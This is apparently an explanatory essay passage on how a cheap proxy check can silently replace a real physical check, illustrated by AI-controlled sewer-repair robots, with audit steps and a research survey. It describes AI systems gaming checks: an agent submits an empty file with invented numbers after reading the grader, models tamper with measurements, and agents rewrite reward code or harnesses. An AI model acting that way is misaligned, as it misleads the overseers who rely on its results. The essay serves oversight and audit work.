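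The two cases may use the same camera and software, but they differ in whether a reader can find out what somebody measured, how often the proxy was wrong and how old that information is. These facts can be lost without anyone lying.

### How the physical check drops out

Suppose a city pays a contractor whose AI-controlled robots seal leaking sewer joints. The contract defines a repaired joint as one that holds air pressure the next day. To test a joint, a crew blocks the pipe on both sides of it and pumps in air, which costs $200. The robot's camera grades every repair for almost nothing. The city could end up paying for good grades instead of watertight joints in at least six ways:

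| Route | What happens | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own flag becomes the label | The robot marks a repair "passed" and the payment software copies the mark | Passes that appear seconds after the work ends, with no pressure reading |
| A backlog postpones the checks | Crews fall behind, and provisional passes stay in place | Paid repairs with a test still pending after months |
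| Only flagged cases get a check | Crews test only the joints with poor camera grades | No tested joint has a good grade |
| An estimate replaces a missing reading | The gauge fails, and the software enters the pressure it expects | Identical or unusually smooth readings |
| The calibration expires | The city corrects the grades with an error rate that predates a new sealant | A correction older than the current materials or software |
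| The claim changes | "Watertight" becomes "completed to standard" | A new definition that no report explains |

Some of these routes appear in earlier cases. Simulated robots recorded failed attempts as successes, the warehouse that opened only flagged boxes reported an error rate of 1.5 percent instead of 5, and A-Lab used "new" to describe compounds that were new to its prediction platform. A backlog is probably the easiest route to excuse, because each postponed test has a good reason. Estimated readings are harder to notice, because they look like physical checks in a spreadsheet.

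### A review, step by step

A reviewer who suspects a silent fallback can work through these steps in order:

1. Pick a payment or a reward at random and trace it back to the instrument that produced the evidence.
2. Calculate the share of decisions that had a physical check of their own, and the age of the latest check.
3. Repeat the physical check on a random sample, without telling the crew how the proxy graded each case.
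4. Plant some known failures and count how many the system catches.
5. Plot the gap between the proxy's pass rate and the physical pass rate over time.
6. Compare the gap with a limit that the overseer set before seeing the results.

The trace should start from the payment, because a reviewer who starts from the test log will find only joints that somebody tested. In the sewer example, the invoice refers to a field marked "passed", which the contractor's software filled in because the camera's grade was above 0.8. The records go no further, so this one trace proves that the city paid for at least one untested joint. A trace that reaches a pressure gauge shows only that one joint was tested, so the reviewer should follow several more from different crews and months. For an AI system in training, the trace starts from a reward in the training log.

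The contractor sealed 4,000 joints during the year, and crews tested 440 of them, or 11 percent. But crews ran the last test on 12 August, 141 days before the end of December, and the contractor updated the robots twice in that time.

The reviewer therefore picks 100 repairs at random from each quarter and sends a crew to test them, which costs $80,000 in all. The sample includes repairs that already have a pressure reading on file, because a recorded reading can be false. The engineers who repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat found false readings.

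| Quarter | Tested at the time | Camera's pass rate | Held pressure in the review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 300 of 1,000 | 96% | 93 of 100 | 3 points |
| April to June | 120 of 1,000 | 97% | 91 of 100 | 6 points |
| July to September | 20 of 1,000 | 98% | 86 of 100 | 12 points |
| October to December | None | 99% | 79 of 100 | 20 points |

The grades rose every quarter while the repairs got worse. Ageing can't explain the decline, because the oldest repairs had the most time to fail yet held up best.

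Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines this gap as the average proxy score minus the average true score, and cautions that the two scores need a common scale and that some of the gap may have been there from the start. A grade of 0.8, for example, can't be compared with a pressure reading until both are converted to pass rates. Subtracting the first quarter's gap of 3 points from the last quarter's 20 leaves 17 points that appeared later. A report should still give both pass rates, because the gap would stay the same if both fell by the same amount.

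The limit can come from Deming's break-even rule. Suppose a leak that the city discovers later costs $2,000 more to fix than one the contractor has to redo at once. Since a test costs $200, testing every joint pays once more than 10 percent of the accepted joints leak. The city could therefore decide in January to stop relying on the camera if a quarterly sample of 100 contains more than ten false passes. If 5 percent of all repairs were false passes, the city would abandon the camera unnecessarily about 1 percent of the time. If 15 percent were, it would miss the problem about 10 percent of the time.

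If the city had tested a sample every quarter, the gap would probably have crossed that limit in September. Testing all the repairs in the last quarter would have cost $200,000 and avoided about $400,000 in later costs. The city should set the limit beforehand, because without one, a manager who sees a 12-point gap in September can blame a wet summer. It also has to decide in advance what "stop relying" means, for instance that it won't pay for any more joints without a pressure test.

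### Planting known failures

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find out what share of leaks the camera catches, because most sampled joints are sound. The 100 retests from the first quarter included only seven leaks. A reviewer can get more leaks to test the camera on by making some faulty joints deliberately.

Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the security officer notices something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it inserted a picture. If it did, the officer has to examine the bag again without the picture, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

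In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Each officer had to see about 100 insertions before 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. By the last half-year the number had risen to 189, because most officers scored so high that the test hardly distinguished between them.

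The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers who did better on the inserted pictures also did better in these covert tests, so the pictures are useful for comparing officers. But the officers found only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the pictures. Some pictures look artificial, and officers see the same ones repeatedly. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in scores came from skill rather than familiarity with the pictures.

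An AI judge could become familiar with planted failures even faster if they end up in its training data, so the reviewer should keep them out of it and vary them. Inserting a picture of a bad joint into the video tests only the grading software, while making a real bad joint also tests the lens, the lighting and the payment system.

The city could prepare 59 joints with a smooth surface and a hidden channel underneath, and have the robots grade them during ordinary work. If the camera rejected all 59, the zero-failure rule would support a false-pass rate below 5 percent for leaks of that kind. The test wouldn't measure how common such leaks are, so the city would still need the random sample. Someone would also have to keep a list of the planted leaks and repair them afterwards.

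### Why the gap can widen during training

If the contractor trains its robots on the camera's grades, one would expect the gap to widen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies, then optimised language models against those proxies. The true score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell while the proxy score was still rising.

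One of their methods involved no training at all. The model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best. For this method the gain in true score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at d = α ÷ 2β and, if the curve holds that far, falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = α ÷ β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline. Proxies trained on more comparisons did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

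More recent work connects the safe amount of training to the number of true judgments behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the average gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons in which a judge said which of two answers was better. K is how far training may move the model, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more training can't raise the limit and may do harm. The formula closely fitted their experiments with language models.

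Because of the logarithm, extra checks raise the limit only slightly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it by 14 percent. If the same law held for sewer joints and each comparison meant testing two of them, that increase would cost $3.6 million. A developer with few physical checks should therefore train less. However, the proof assumes that nobody chooses the comparisons based on the results, so it doesn't cover checks aimed at behaviour that training has just produced. Those checks may be more useful.

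A single measurement of the gap can come too early. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge known weaknesses, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. They could then subtract the bonus and track the score without it. The model learned to exploit the weakness in six of eight set-ups, but it started anywhere from training step 68 to step 478, so a single check at step 60 would have missed all six.

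Wang and colleagues counted the hacking as having started only when two signals passed preset thresholds: the gap between the scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. Checking both is a good idea for physical work too, because a gap alone doesn't show what caused it. The city's reviewer could cut open a few leaking joints that got good grades and count how many have a smooth skin of sealant over a hole.

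Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looked for the shortcut in the training logs without seeing the clean score. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, while two simpler monitors missed the hacking in three of the six runs. This method works when the shortcut is visible in the text of the logs, but nobody can tell from a log whether a physical joint leaks.

Warning signs may appear before the proxy and the outcome diverge. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to predict where the test results would be wrong before they began cheating regularly, and this ability predicted how soon and how badly they would cheat.

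The cause can also be how the reward is added up. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the model earned separate points for good working habits and for correct answers. At step 1,302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy was falling, and only testing on questions held back from training revealed this. The suggested remedy is to reward the habits only when the answer is correct. For the sewer robots, that would require a pressure test for every reward, so it doesn't help a developer who can't afford the tests.

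The gap can also widen without training. Wahi reports that revising the instructions to a language model that looked for defects raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, because the new instructions used vocabulary that the judge rated highly. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change. A contractor that tries ten camera angles and keeps the one with the best grades could widen the gap in the same way.

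### When the system affects the sensor

A system might also earn a good reading by interfering with the measurement. For example, a robot that left its arm pressed against a joint during the air test would keep the pressure up without sealing anything, and the physical check would then record a success too.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which a system manipulates several measurements at once to make a failed task look successful. Using more sensors doesn't help if the system can fool all of them. In one of the paper's test sets, short programs simulate a vault with a diamond in it and report the shine, hardness and description of the contents. All three readings are good when the diamond is there, but they are also good when a hard rock has replaced it and altered code produces the shine and description readings.

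As a defence, they propose training a detector on simple cases that people fully understand, then using it on cases that people don't. The techniques they tried did better than simple baselines on most of their four test sets, but left considerable room for improvement. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the results aren't evidence that AI systems tamper on their own.

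They assume that nobody can find out the truth in the difficult cases. In physical work someone often can, because a crew can dig up one joint even if it can't dig up a thousand. The crew should bring its own gauge and move the robot away first.

There is now some evidence of AI agents doing such things in software. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 long computer tasks that contained shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero to 13.9 percent across models. In one run, the agent was supposed to train a prediction model and measure its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that the program only checked for a file and three numbers, and submitted an empty file with made-up numbers. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to grading files, cut exploits by 87.7 percent without reducing success on the tasks.

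Direct tampering with the reward looks rarer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward code. This happened in under 1 percent of cases in new settings, and further training didn't eliminate it. The review considers the evidence weak because the conditions were artificial. But low rates may matter more in agents that modify their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such agents pass tampered components on to later versions, so the damage can accumulate.

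### What to do when nobody can afford the check

Sometimes the review shows that the physical check has disappeared and there is no money to restore it. The overseer still has several honest options, most of which work better together.

The cheapest option is to narrow the claim. The city can report that the camera showed no gap in 99 percent of the joints, and leave out the word "watertight". This costs nothing, takes effect immediately, and lets readers decide how much the grades are worth. The joints still leak as much as before, and the city may want to pay less for them.

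The city can also judge the process by checking whether the robot cleaned the joint, heated the sealant to the right temperature and let it set for long enough. Supporters of process-based oversight argue that the results of long tasks are expensive or impossible to collect, whereas people can judge a short step the same day. They also argue that this kind of oversight is safer, because a system that is not rewarded for the final measurement has no reason to fake it. If people understand what each step contributes, they can have some confidence in the result without seeing it.

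One objection is that this won't last. Once a company can measure any overall result, it can tune the whole system to improve that number, and the separate steps gradually lose their meaning. This happened in image recognition and language processing, where systems trained as a whole overtook those that people had divided into parts. A possible reply is that separate parts can be cheaper, because a company can reuse the same vision software in many robots. That may preserve the division, but it doesn't ensure that anyone judges each part by whether it does its own job.

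Critics also doubt that a long procedure is easier to understand than a system trained for one clear result, and they would rather spend scarce expert time on defining the result better. Their objection is reasonable for a procedure with a thousand steps, but the procedure for a sewer joint has perhaps five, and a better definition of "watertight" doesn't make the pressure test cheaper.

A fixed procedure may also rule out methods better than the ones people know. The city could allow a new method once a batch of joints made with it has passed the pressure test.

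A system can also complete a required step without achieving its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call the required tools but don't really use what the tools return. A robot could likewise run its heater for the required ten minutes without touching the joint. An AI system's own account of its work is also becoming less dependable as a way to monitor it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A temperature sensor on the joint is therefore better evidence than the robot's own log.

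Even good process evidence depends on earlier physical checks. Engineers have tested many joints, so they know that clean joints and a long setting time prevent leaks. Judging the process is therefore sensible for established methods, but not for a sealant that nobody has used before.

Another option is to keep the work reversible. If the robot fits a removable sleeve instead of injecting resin, fixing a mistake takes a second visit instead of an excavation. The sleeve may cost more or wear out sooner, and it helps only if somebody discovers the mistake.

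Releasing the robots in stages limits how much can go wrong before the city has evidence. The city could begin with 60 joints and test them all for $12,000. If none leaked, it could be fairly confident that the leak rate was below 5 percent. It could then allow another 600 repairs, where a 5 percent leak rate would mean 30 leaks and $60,000 in later costs. Stages are much less useful against slow failures, because a joint that fails in its second winter will pass every stage unless one lasts two winters.

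For slow failures, it makes more sense for the city to hold back part of the payment until the repair has had time to fail. The contractor then has a reason to care about leaks that the camera misses, and the city doesn't have to test anything in advance. But the amount held back has to be large enough to cover the average loss from leaks. If a repair costs $1,000 and the city holds back 10 percent, that is enough only while no more than 5 percent of the joints leak. At the 21 percent in the last quarter of the example, it would cover less than 25 percent of the average loss. Somebody also has to notice the leaks before the money is due, and a contractor that expects to wait years for its money will probably charge more.

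The remaining option is not to deploy the robots. This is right when a hidden failure would do serious and permanent harm and none of the cheaper safeguards would prevent it, as might be the case for a sewer beside a drinking-water well. But the old joints will keep leaking in the meantime, and repairs by the city's own crews may be no better tested. Before the city rejects the robots for lack of evidence, it should find out when anyone last tested its crews' repairs with air pressure.
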